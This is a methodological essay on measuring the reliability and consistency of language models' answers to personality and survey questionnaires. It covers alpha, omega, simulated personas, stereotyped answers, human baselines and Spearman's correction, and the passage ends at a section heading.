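The general form of the Spearman–Brown formula shows how much reliability depends on the number of items. If *k* items have equal variances and an average correlation of *r* with one another, the reliability of their total is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With an average correlation of 0.20, the total of four items has a reliability of 0.50, and the total of twenty has a reliability of 0.83.

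Alpha treats every item as an equally strong sign of the trait. McDonald's omega drops this assumption by using a factor model, in which each answer depends partly on a hidden trait, or factor, and partly on error specific to the item. The strength of an item's link to the factor is its loading, λ, and its error variance is θ:

omega = (sum of λ)² / [(sum of λ)² + sum of θ]

For four items with a variance of 1 and loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the loadings add up to 3.0 and the error variances to 1.7, so omega is 3.0² / (3.0² + 1.7), or 0.84. A variant called hierarchical omega counts only the variance from a general factor that all the items share, not from factors that affect just some of them.

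A high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. A 12-item test might have six items about sociability and six about tidiness. If items on the same subject correlate at 0.6 and items on different subjects don't correlate at all, alpha is 0.82, even though the total mixes two unrelated traits. To detect this, researchers have to check whether a one-factor model reproduces the correlations between the items.

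### Creating differences between respondents

If a model gives the same answers every time, the item variances and the variance of the total are all zero, and alpha is undefined. When Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a personality questionnaire without assigning them a persona, most items produced no variation, even at a temperature of 1. If a model's answers vary, but independently from item to item, alpha is expected to be about zero, however small the variation.

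Researchers therefore create differences by using personas, varying the prompt or testing several models. Their choice largely determines the result. Suppose a model's score on a 1-to-5 scale has an error variance of 0.25 whichever persona it plays:

| Panel of personas | True variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar personalities | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A more varied group | 1.0 | 0.80 |
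| Half extremely shy, half extremely outgoing | 4.0 | 0.94 |

The model is equally noisy in all three panels. A researcher could raise its reliability from 0.50 to 0.94 just by writing more extreme personas.

When each version of a prompt counts as a separate respondent, an effect of the wording can look like a real difference in personality and raise alpha. For example, one introductory phrase might make a model describe itself as more outgoing on every item, which a test of rewording would count as inconsistency. Sühr and colleagues also tried a more artificial method, in which they fixed the answer to the first item and let the model answer the other 59 with its earlier answers in view. Any differences between those "respondents" started with an answer the researchers had chosen.

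Alpha computed across several models depends on which ones the researcher includes. A set of closely related models from one company may produce a low value, and adding a few very different models may raise it.

Reliability in human surveys also depends on the sample, but researchers can sample from the population they want to describe. When simulated respondents stand in for a real public, researchers can justify their choice of personas in a similar way, by matching them to members of that public. When a model answers as itself, it is unclear what population a set of personas would represent.

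### High coefficients and the missing traits

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to apply these standards to models. They combined 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale to make 1,250 prompt profiles. Each profile served as one respondent to a 300-item test of the Big Five personality traits. The biographies mostly mentioned hobbies, jobs and family, with details such as gardening or living on a farm.

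Serapio-García and colleagues gave the model each item separately, so its earlier answers could not influence later ones. They required alpha, omega and Guttman's lambda 6 to reach at least 0.70. Lambda 6 measures how well the other items on a scale predict each item.

A later version of the paper covers 18 models. The larger instruction-tuned ones passed easily, with alphas of 0.95–0.98 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.95–0.97 for GPT-4o. PaLM 62B, a base model, had alphas from −0.55 to 0.67. Alpha is negative when the total score varies less than it would if the items were unrelated, which happens when answers that should go together tend to move in opposite directions. The researchers ranked the answer options by probability instead of sampling an answer, so run-to-run noise doesn't explain the low alphas, and a model can give the same answers every time and still have a very low alpha.

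PaLM 62B's omega rounded to 1.00 on all five traits, so a researcher who reported only omega would have called its answers almost perfectly reliable. The paper's printed formula for omega also differs from the standard one, which makes the values harder to interpret. Requiring all three coefficients to pass was a sensible precaution. The researchers had to drop two items before they could calculate another model's reliability, because its answer to each never varied across the 1,250 profiles.

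The threshold of 0.70 is also much easier to reach on a long test. With 60 items per trait, an average correlation of just 0.04 between items is enough, while a trait with 12 items needs about 0.16. An alpha barely above 0.70 on a long test is therefore fairly weak evidence. Test length alone doesn't explain alphas as high as 0.97, which require an average correlation of about 0.35 even with 60 items.

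Sühr and colleagues argued that such coefficients could be high even when a test did not measure the intended traits. They gave Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 60-item Big Five questionnaire while the models played 100 personas. They then tested whether factor models of human personality fitted the answers, using the comparative fit index. This index measures how much better a factor model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and Sühr and colleagues required at least 0.95. The table shows averages across the five traits when the models could see their earlier answers:

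| Respondents | Alpha | Omega | Fit with one factor per trait | Fit with three sub-factors per trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Llama 2 had higher coefficients than people, but its answers fitted the one-factor model far worse. Sühr and colleagues concluded that neither alpha nor omega can be interpreted as reliability when the factor model fails. When they analysed all five traits together, the items formed five clear groups, one for each trait, in people's answers but not in any language model's.

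The comparison with people is weaker than it appears. People's answers also failed the one-factor test, with a fit almost identical to GPT-4's, so by the same strict rule their alpha would be hard to interpret too. People's answers fit much better with three sub-factors per trait, but those figures came from another study. If the three sub-factors are allowed to correlate, the one-factor model is a special case of the larger one, so adding sub-factors should hardly ever reduce the fit. But GPT-4's fit fell from 0.78 to 0.55, which suggests that the analysis treated the sub-factors as unrelated or that the estimation went wrong. One hundred personas is also a small sample for a 60-item factor analysis.

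Sühr and colleagues' simplest test avoids these problems. On another questionnaire, they compared trait scores from direct statements with scores from reversed ones, such as "I am introverted" on a scale of extraversion, which should be similar. The average gap was close to zero among more than a million people who had taken the test online. The models tended to agree with both kinds of statement, which produced average gaps of 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two on a five-point scale. GPT-4's gap was larger than those of 89% of people, which is unusual but well within the human range.

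This tendency to agree can distort alpha in either direction. If all the statements on a scale are worded in the same direction, respondents who agree with everything appear to have more of the trait, which raises alpha. If the scale mixes direct and reversed statements, agreeing with both lowers it.

Serapio-García and colleagues also gave the models a second Big Five questionnaire, and for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average. They considered factor analysis unsuitable because they had reused the same biographies many times, so the profiles did not vary as independently as real individuals. When they tried it anyway, more than 72% of the items were linked to the expected trait for their two best models, compared with less than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B. The reuse of biographies also means that the 1,250 profiles provide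 less evidence about alpha than 1,250 people would.

Both teams tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but with different questionnaires and prompts, so both results could be correct. Those models are several generations old. In their 2026 audit of simulated employees, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the factors in newer models' answers with those in people's. They shuffled the items 500 times to measure how well the factors would match by chance. For work performance, all 30 models with a usable solution matched better than chance. For work engagement, 27 of 37 did, and for attitudes to change, only 16 of 37. Newer models therefore reproduce the structure of some questionnaires, but researchers still have to check each one.

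### Consistent scores and actual behaviour

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* avoided alpha and factor analysis because both require a sample of individuals. It treated each of 13 open models as one individual and measured how many answers stayed the same after small changes to the test. This method needs no invented respondents, but its result cannot be compared with a human alpha.

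The researchers judged reliability to be moderate overall. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as the 150 people in the human baseline. Changing the punctuation at the end of the prompt also made little difference, and most models kept at least 75% of their answers. But reversing the order of the options had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism test, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism test.

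They then checked whether the scores matched the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to large American cities. For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas. If the tests worked, a model with a high sexism score should also have written more sexist letters.

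Across models, higher sexism and racism scores correlated moderately to strongly with less biased behaviour. Morality scores correlated weakly with biased behaviour, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. Within a model family, larger models tended to get lower racism scores but give more biased housing recommendations.

A likely reason is that the test items are blunt. One is the statement that women seek power by getting control over men. Developers train models to reject statements like this, but the training may not affect subtler choices, such as which adjectives to use in a letter. Scores for sexism and racism were positively correlated, as they are in people, which seemed to support the tests' validity, but a general tendency to reject offensive statements would produce the same correlation.

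The negative correlations are imprecise. One model could not do the tasks properly, which left 12, several of which were different sizes of the same model. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. The study also used only one task for each subject. It is evidence that a low sexism score does not show that a model is safe, but it is weaker evidence that such scores generally predict the opposite behaviour.

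### When a higher alpha is a bad sign

A simulated public can have a higher alpha than the real one because the model has turned each person into a stereotype. Suppose a model simulates the five people from the first example:

| Simulated person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
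| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Variance | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 10.0 |

The average total is still 12, and the people are in the same order. But nobody chooses 1 or 5, and each person's answers vary much less from item to item. The real person C gave answers from 2 to 4, while the simulated C always gives 3. Alpha is now 4/3 × (1 − 2.8/10), or 0.96, compared with 0.86 for the real people. It rose because the item variances shrank by 56% and the variance of the total by only 44%.

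Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found this kind of excessive coherence in their simulated employees. Each questionnaire contained several subscales, such as vigour and dedication within work engagement. The simulated employees had a higher alpha than the real ones in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale, and the median difference across all combinations was 0.05.

Subscales that measure different things also tended to merge in the models' answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the correlations between items on different subscales with those between items on the same subscale. A ratio above 0.85 is commonly taken as a sign that two subscales are not distinct. Among real employees, 4 of the 12 pairs of subscales (33%) exceeded that ratio, compared with an average of 67% for the models. A model might, for example, treat "hardworking" as the theme of a persona and give it high scores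 for both doing its own tasks well and helping colleagues, even though real people can be good at only one of these.

Alpha alone would not have shown that the simulated employees' answers differed from those of real employees. On the full scale of attitudes to change, every model's alpha was within 0.08 of the human value, yet simple classifiers could distinguish the simulated employees from real ones almost perfectly. A statistical program with no language model, which generated random answers with the same spread and correlations as the real data, came closer to the human alpha than most of the models did, and the classifiers could not reliably distinguish its answers from real ones.

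Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė partly attribute the high alphas to the models' narrow range of answers. A narrow range alone cannot explain them, because if every answer moved halfway towards its item's average, all the variances would fall to a quarter and alpha would stay the same. But alpha, like other reliability coefficients, is normally lower in a sample of real people who are unusually alike, so a high alpha is more suspicious in a narrow simulated sample than in a varied one.

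In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) compared human and simulated answers to a survey of digital skills. They used answers from 6,245 Korean adults to 14 items about tasks such as sending files and scanning for malware. They then had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 personas whose age, education, region and sex matched the population. The simulated answers had an alpha of about 0.94, close to the human value, even though the personas differed little in skill. When Song and Hong simulated human-like respondents with equally narrow differences in skill, alpha was lower.

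Their model answered each item in a separate request, so it could not have used earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. Seeing earlier answers seems to add some coherence. In Sühr and colleagues' study, it raised alpha from 0.85 to 0.94 for Llama 2 and from 0.90 to 0.92 for GPT-4. But a persona can make answers too coherent even when the model cannot see its earlier ones.

The high alpha did not show that the personas included almost no one with poor digital skills. Real people chose the lowest answer, "not at all", in 21.5% of their responses about computers and 13.7% of those about mobile devices, while the personas chose it in 0.2% and 0.3%. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86% said that they could not do any of the computer tasks, but no persona in that group said so. A researcher who piloted the questionnaire on the model would probably have merged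 the two lowest answers and added harder items. Merging those answers would have given about a quarter of the real people the lowest possible computer score, so the survey could no longer have told them apart.

*From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) offers a more favourable explanation for models' high alphas. It reports a mean alpha of 0.87 for models and 0.75 for people, with models' alphas higher on 16 of 18 psychological scales. It attributes the difference to noise in people's answers, because people get distracted, misread items and change mood. On this view, models' answers show more clearly how the traits are related.

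Less noise probably explains some of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it. In the example with five people, a total variance of 18 and an alpha of 0.86 imply a true variance of about 15.5, and removing all the noise could not reduce the total variance below that. The simulated total had a variance of 10, so the simulation must also have lost real differences between people.

Song and Hong's results imply a reliability of about 0.92 for people's computer scores and 0.87 for their mobile scores, so noise accounted for roughly 8% and 13% of the variance. The personas' scores had 62% less variance than people's for computer skills and 47% less for mobile skills. Most of the missing variation must therefore have been real differences in skill.

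Less noise also doesn't explain why subscales merge. If all items are about equally noisy, removing the noise would strengthen correlations within and between subscales in the same proportion, leaving the ratio of between-subscale to within-subscale correlations unchanged. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found higher ratios, which suggests that the models treated different traits as more alike than people do.

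One of their items, "I don't like changes", shows where the coherence can come from. Each persona's profile included a rating of how relevant recent changes at work were to that person. The models relied heavily on this rating and usually answered as if people who found the changes irrelevant disliked change. The correlation between relevance and dislike averaged −0.72 in the models' answers but was only −0.14 among the real employees. One woman had rated the changes 9 out of 10 for relevance and expressed the strongest dislike of change in the group of 30. Gemini 3 Flash simulated her 20 times and answered each time that she did not dislike change.

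Across models, the average correlation between a persona's answer to this item and the real person's was 0.05. If a model applies the same assumption to every item about change, its answers will be consistent with one another and Cronbach's alpha will be high, even though the answers contain almost no information about the person.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told six models to use the full scale and vary their answers as a real person would. The spread of each persona's answers grew from 0.82 to 0.99 points, compared with 1.19 for real people, but the correlations between items became no more realistic. Showing the models three real employees' answers made almost no difference.

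More information about each person may help more. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared simulated people based on a few demographic facts with others based on many of a real person's survey answers. They measured item variance separately from the correlations between items, and treated a high alpha with little variance as a sign of stereotyping. The demographic profiles produced consistent answers with too little variety.

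Garzón and colleagues then tried to reproduce an earlier study of retirement saving. In that study, people's savings depended on their knowledge of retirement planning, their risk tolerance and how much they thought about the future, and the effect of each depended on the others. Both kinds of simulation reproduced the separate effects. Interactions between these factors appeared only in the simulation based on survey answers, and their size and direction did not always match the original study.

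## Would people pass the consistency tests set for models?

In many consistency tests for language models, each item has several versions, and a model passes the item only if it gives the same answer to all of them. Few researchers have given people a test like this. Judging from their retest agreement, though, people would fail a large share of the items on attitude questions.

### Passing only if every answer matches

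Suppose a yes/no item has five versions, and a person gives their usual answer to each one with probability *p*. If *x* stands for *p*(1 − *p*), then:

retest agreement = 1 − 2*x*

chance of five identical answers = *p*⁵ + (1 − *p*)⁵ = 1 − 5*x* + 5*x*²

In the General Social Survey retests of the 1970s, people repeated about 80–85% of their answers to attitude questions. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question independently each time, with a fixed probability of saying yes. If two answers agree 80% of the time, the probability of yes multiplied by the probability of no, *x*, is 0.10. The chance of five identical answers is then 1 − 5*x* + 5*x*², or 55%, so this person would fail almost half the questions on a test that requires the same answer five times.

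That calculation assumes that every item is equally noisy. At the other extreme, a person might have fixed answers to 60% of the items and toss a coin on the other 40%. Agreement is still 0.80, because two tosses match half the time. But five tosses all match only one time in 16, so the pass rate is 0.60 + 0.40/16, or 62.5%. Any other mixture of stable and unstable answers with the same agreement gives a pass rate between these two.

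| Retest agreement | Pass rate if all items are equally noisy | Pass rate if answers are either fixed or coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 55% | 62.5% |
| 0.85 | 65% | 72% |
| 0.90 | 76% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 91% |

The pass rate also depends on the number of versions. With agreement of 0.80 and equal noise, it is 70% for three versions, 55% for five and 30% for ten. Adding versions makes any imperfect respondent look worse, so a pass rate means little unless the number of versions is reported with it.

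Consistency scores are also easier to interpret when compared with pure guessing. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), five models answered each two-option question about made-up words three times. In the baseline condition, they gave the same answer all three times on between 20% and 58% of items. Guessing would have produced 25%, so the lowest score, from OpenAI's o4-mini, was worse than chance. Because there were only two options, the highest score means that any two answers to the same item matched 72% of the time on average.

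Lunardi and colleagues found that, on average, models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of about 70–85% of benchmark questions. On yes/no items with five versions, that would correspond to agreement of roughly 0.84 to 0.94. This is higher than the estimate for people's attitudes, but benchmark questions have correct answers, and people are also more consistent about facts than about opinions.

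The calculation treats the five versions as repeats of the same question. People will pass less often if the wording itself changes their answers, and more often if they recognize the question and remember what they said. The 55–62.5% is therefore an estimate of the effect of random noise alone.

Some direct evidence suggests that people do badly when a single slip counts as failure. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared people with nine models that stood in for survey respondents. In one task, respondents stated their belief assuming that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99% of scientists agreed. Belief should presumably not fall as agreement rises, but about 48% of people's sets of answers contained at least one drop, compared with none of the models' sets. Even a tiny drop counted, so many of these people may have followed the expected pattern quite closely.

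### People and models on the same questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang gave people and models the same questions in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They had GPT-4 write questions about topics such as euthanasia and women's rights, with about five wordings of each question. They tested GPT-4o and several open models, most with at least 34 billion parameters. They also recruited 165 people online in the United States. Of these, 81 answered every wording of a question, and the other 84 answered several related questions about one topic.

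The inconsistency score measures how far a respondent's answers differed from one another, on a scale from 0 to about 0.46. On related questions, people averaged 0.29, the chat version of Llama 3 0.19, and its base version 0.12. Overall, the large models were at least as consistent as people on both related questions and paraphrases. The chat models and people also tended to be inconsistent about the same topics. Both changed their answers a lot on euthanasia but hardly at all on women's rights, whereas the base models were about equally consistent across topics.

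The comparison put people at a disadvantage in one respect, because they had to answer yes or no while the researchers read the models' probabilities directly. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 55% to 45% when the wording changes, the measured difference between its two answers is less than 1% of the maximum. A person whose leaning shifts by the same amount may switch from yes to no, the largest possible change. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated people's inconsistency. With another measure, the gap between people and models was smaller.

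The test was easy for people in another respect. The typical participant finished in two and a half minutes, so those who saw several wordings of one question could easily remember their earlier answers.

The score for related questions is also hard to interpret as inconsistency. One question on euthanasia is whether it should be legal, and another is whether people could misuse it if it were. Every answer counts as either support for the topic or opposition to it, so someone who answers yes to both appears to contradict themselves, even though plenty of sensible people want to legalize things they know carry risks.

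Moore and colleagues also compared models' answers across English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They found the models fairly consistent but had no human baseline for either comparison, partly because people who speak several languages are difficult to recruit. The wordings may also not all have been equivalent. When bilingual people were shown sets of paraphrases in Chinese, German or Japanese, they judged that all the versions asked the same thing 69% of the time.

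Chidichimo and colleagues repeated the paraphrase comparison with newer models. People's answers to different wordings matched about 85% of the time. Llama 4 Scout's answers matched 90% of the time, and the answers of the other eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, matched 100% of the time. At these rates, on a test with five versions of each item, people would pass 65–72% of the items and those eight models would pass them all.

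People were more consistent than some of the models. On three pairs of identically worded personality items, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models did better, including Gemma at 99%, but Qwen repeated its answer only 54% of the time. When two statements had opposite meanings, people endorsed or rejected both about 8% of the time, compared with 21% for Scout and 24% for Qwen. Scout repeated 93% of its answers to the duplicate items, so it would do better than people on a test of repetition but worse on a test of reversal. Chidichimo and colleagues note that endorsing opposite statements isn't always a contradiction, because someone can be quiet at work and noisy at home.

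Most of these researchers work for Artificial Societies, the company the benchmark is named after. Their results nevertheless agree with those of Moore and colleagues, who tested much older models.

### A bar set by 16 people

A human baseline can also help researchers screen models before a study. In *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, Ai, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' descriptions of their own personalities matched the choices they made in everyday scenarios. They first used 80 personality statements to check which models answered reliably enough. They gave the same statements to 16 people, all native Chinese speakers with good English, and used the results as a guide.

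Ai and colleagues first measured consistency, based on how many of a person's answers on each trait pointed the same way after the scores of negative statements were reversed. They rescaled it so that 0 was the lowest possible result and 1 meant every answer pointed the same way. People averaged 0.73, which means about 87% of their answers pointed in the majority direction. On the second measure, split-half reliability, people averaged 0.69. This was calculated for each respondent separately, by correlating matched statements in the two halves, so it isn't comparable with a coefficient that measures differences between people.

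| Respondent | Consistency | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 16 people, average | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 16 people, lowest score | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Vicuna-33b | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Zephyr-7b | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Ai and colleagues accepted five models, including Vicuna-33b, which scored below the human average on both measures. They rejected Mistral-7b and Zephyr-7b. The cutoff seems to have been the score of the least consistent of the 16 people. That makes it unreliable, because a different group of 16 could easily have included someone who scored below Mistral's 0.46.

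The models also had a large statistical advantage. Ai and colleagues ran each of five versions of the instructions ten times and averaged all the valid answers, while people answered only once. Averaging can make even an erratic respondent look reliable. If single answers have a reliability of 0.30, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 50 × 0.30 / (1 + 49 × 0.30), or 0.96, for the average of 50. GPT-4's scores therefore reflect its average tendency rather than single answers like those people gave. GPT-4's perfect consistency score is also not necessarily a good sign, since a model can get one by answering as a stereotype.

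In the main experiment, people's self-descriptions were within one point of their scenario choices, on a seven-point scale, for 85% of the 180 pairs. The figure was 79% for GPT-4, which was within the human range, but only 47–53% for the other four models. GPT-3.5 had scored much higher than people on both reliability tests, yet its self-descriptions often failed to match its choices. These models are now old, so the result is more useful as a warning about the method than as evidence about current systems.

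### Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency

Researchers also use people's consistency to judge predictions. If people change their answers after two weeks, it seems unfair to expect a model to predict all of them. Park and colleagues therefore planned in advance to report a normalized accuracy:

normalized accuracy = model's accuracy / person's retest agreement

In one study, the best prompted simulation correctly predicted 72.8% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, while people repeated 79.5% of their own answers when asked again. Retest agreement is not a true ceiling, so the ratio of these averages, 0.92, does not mean that the simulation achieved 92% of what is possible.

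A model that always predicts a person's usual answer can match them more often than they match themselves. If someone gives their usual answer to each yes/no item 88.7% of the time, the model is right 88.7% of the time, while the person's retest agreement is only 80%. The model's normalized accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by the person's retest agreement, is then 0.887/0.80, or 1.11.

How far the true ceiling lies above retest agreement depends on how the noise is spread across items. If someone has fixed answers to 60% of items and tosses a coin on the rest, no model can reliably predict more than 80% of their answers, which is also their expected retest agreement. An average such as 79.5% is not enough to tell how common such respondents are. If all the items had been yes/no, the ceiling would have been between 79.5% and 88.4%, and the simulation would have reached between 82% and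 92% of it.

The ratio also doesn't account for how easy the task is. Park and colleagues found that choosing the most common answer to every item, without knowing anything about the person, was 59.3% accurate. Dividing that by 79.5% still gives a ratio of 0.75. A better measure is the share of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% that the simulation closed, which is about two-thirds. If the true ceiling were 88.4%, that share would be less than half.

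People may also have temporary moods or views that affect everything they say in one sitting. Park and colleagues gave the simulation an interview and survey answers from the first round, then scored it against other answers from the same round. When they scored it against second-round answers instead, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. Some of the information the simulation was given seems to have been true only for a while. Retest agreement is therefore an awkward benchmark, because it penalizes people for changes that a model scored against first-round answers never has to predict.

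Park and colleagues found that the ratio also doesn't work for average error, because some people gave exactly the same answers in both rounds, which would mean dividing by zero. Their main text reports accuracy and retest agreement side by side, and a supplementary table gives the normalized scores. This is sensible because readers can see both figures and are less likely to mistake the ratio for a percentage of a perfect score.

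### One person or a panel

So far, the human baseline has been the consistency of individuals. Groups are far more consistent, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026), people rated from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to follow from another, such as worse traffic than usual after an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of the 210 items.

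The researchers then gave 30 of the items to 30 new people. The average ratings from the two groups correlated at 0.98. With a third group and slightly different instructions, the correlation with the original averages was 0.97.

The 0.98 correlation is the wrong baseline for a single run of a model because it compares averages of 28 people. By the Spearman–Brown formula, such averages will correlate at 0.98 if the ratings of any two individuals correlate at only about 0.64. Even that lower figure would measure how similar two people's ratings are. The study can't show how consistently one person answers, because nobody rated the same items twice.

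Kamath and colleagues ran each of eight models 30 times per item and found that the models' ratings almost never varied as much as people's. Gemini 3's varied less on every item. Repeated runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a varied group of people. But the study compared these runs with ratings from different people, so it does not show that a model is more consistent than an individual.

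The right baseline depends on how people will use the model's answers. If a researcher wants to replace the average of a panel, the model should be judged against the 0.98. If the model is supposed to represent a particular person, it should be compared with a retest of that person. Using the wrong baseline can make a model look better or worse than it is. A model that is less consistent than the panel's average may still be more consistent than any single member, and a model can match the average while imitating individual members poorly.

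### What a fair baseline needs

People and models should answer the same items, because difficult items make both less consistent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models' classifications of a text generally changed more between prompts when human coders had disagreed about it, although the pattern varied between models. Models would have a low pass rate on a test full of ambiguous items, and people probably would too.

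The unit and the statistic also have to be the same for people and models. One answer from a person should be compared with one run of a model, not with an average of 50 runs. If people can only say yes or no, the model's probabilities should be turned into yes/no answers before its consistency is calculated. People and models should also get the same number of versions of each question, because all-or-nothing scores fall quickly as that number rises.

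Timing is harder to match, because no interval between people's answers rules out both memory and real changes of mind. Researchers can at least report the interval and include a group that answers the same wording twice, the same interval apart.

Attention checks can affect the result more than any of this. If 85% of participants answer carefully, with agreement of 0.85 and equal noise across items, and the other 15% click at random, overall agreement falls to about 0.80 and the pass rate on five versions falls from 65% to 56%. The 15% figure is realistic, since 30 of 195 people in Moore and colleagues' study failed checks that required them to pick out a particular word from each question. Kamath and colleagues scattered five checks among their items and excluded everyone who failed more than one.

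Excluding careless people makes the human baseline harder for models to beat. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing models with people who are trying, but a researcher simulating an ordinary online survey may want to know how all the participants behaved.

Studies of models need a similar rule for unusable answers. In Chidichimo and colleagues' tests, Gemma failed to rate the personality item "Tell the truth" in 478 of 512 attempts, apparently because it treated the item as an instruction. Ai and colleagues started with 12 models, dropped five whose answers made no sense, and then rejected two more as unreliable. If a study removes models that fail but keeps inattentive people, or the other way round, the comparison will favour the group that was screened. Reporting results with and without exclusions would show how much this affects the comparison.

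### Should models only have to match people?

The case for a human standard is strong when a model simulates survey respondents. Chidichimo and colleagues argue that such a model should match people's level of agreement, and they count both excess consistency and excess noise as errors. On that view, the eight models that never changed their answers between paraphrases did worse than Scout, which was closest to the human figure.

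One can also argue for the human standard when a model answers as itself. People change some of their answers too, so critics who sometimes infer from a few changed answers that a model has no values to measure would have to conclude the same about people. Moore and colleagues point out that social scientists have learned a great deal from surveys even though people are inconsistent. A model that is as consistent as people could be studied in much the same way, although consistency alone would not show that it has values or that those values are good.

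The argument is much weaker when people rely on a model's answers. Nobody would accept a calculator that made as many mistakes as a typical adult. Someone who gets the wrong advice about a medicine from a model is not helped by knowing that a tired pharmacist might also give two different answers to the same question. A model used this way should be judged by how much harm an inconsistent answer can do, and human performance does not measure that.

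A model's inconsistency may also cause more trouble than the same amount in people. A thousand advisers will tend to be misled by different phrases, so their mistakes will partly cancel out. If a thousand users consult one model, a phrase that causes a mistake will cause it for everyone who uses that phrase. Someone who wants a particular answer can also try hundreds of wordings on a model in an afternoon, which no human adviser would tolerate. Making a model as consistent as people are on average offers little protection against this.

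A defender of the human standard could object to demanding perfect consistency, because training a model to repeat itself could make its mistakes more stable without making them rarer. It could also make the model less likely to respond to a difference in meaning that the tester overlooked. These are good reasons to test accuracy and reversed questions alongside consistency, but they don't justify tolerating a model that recommends different doses depending on how a question is punctuated.

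Moore and colleagues leave open whether inconsistency in their tests is good or bad, and call for research on where consistency is warranted. That probably depends on how the model is used. A model that gives advice should be as consistent as the decision requires, even if no human adviser is that consistent. A human baseline is still useful because it can expose test items whose versions differ in meaning.

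## Correcting for random error

A model predicts people's answers less accurately when either its answers or theirs are noisy. Survey researchers can correct for random error by adjusting a correlation for the unreliability of the two measures, averaging repeated answers, or interviewing people three times to separate error from real change. These methods all rest on assumptions about how errors arise. Some of these assumptions suit language models better than people, but models violate others.

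### Spearman's correction

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for how strongly two measures would correlate if neither contained noise. To derive it, write each measure as a true score plus an error:

X = τ₁ + ε₁ and Y = τ₂ + ε₂

If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores or with each other, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which is the same as the covariance of the true scores. They do add to the spread of each measure. By the definition of reliability, the standard deviation of the true scores is √R times that of the observed answers. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

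observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

and therefore

true correlation = observed correlation / √(R₁ × R₂)

Disattenuation corrects an observed correlation for random error by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two items' reliabilities. Suppose people's real views on taxes and welfare correlate at 0.60, and the survey items measuring them have reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.80. The square root of 0.50 × 0.80 is 0.63, so the observed correlation would be only 0.60 × 0.63 = 0.38. Dividing 0.38 by 0.63 recovers the 0.60.

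*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the correction formula, including that errors average to zero for every respondent. The classical model guarantees this by defining the true score as the respondent's average answer, but this definition also makes any constant bias part of the true score. If a language model always answers as a stereotype of the person, the stereotype becomes part of the true score, and the correction does not remove it.

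The formula also assumes that errors in the two measures are independent. This assumption fails if someone is in a bad mood and gives gloomy answers to both questions, or if a model makes a stray choice and sticks to it for the rest of a conversation. The shared error looks like a real relationship, and the correction enlarges it. Li and Ni measured this problem in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. They calculated two scores for how difficult each picture was to learn. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors correlated at 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15. Taking the two measures from separate runs solves the problem, and this is much easier to do with a model than with a person.

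The last assumption is that no single run shifts every respondent's answers in the same way, as a prompt would if it made all simulated people more agreeable. Such a shift does not affect a correlation within one run, because everyone moves together. But it lowers some reliability coefficients, including the simplest intraclass correlation, because they include it as noise. Dividing by that lower reliability would overcorrect the correlation.

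### Whose noise to remove

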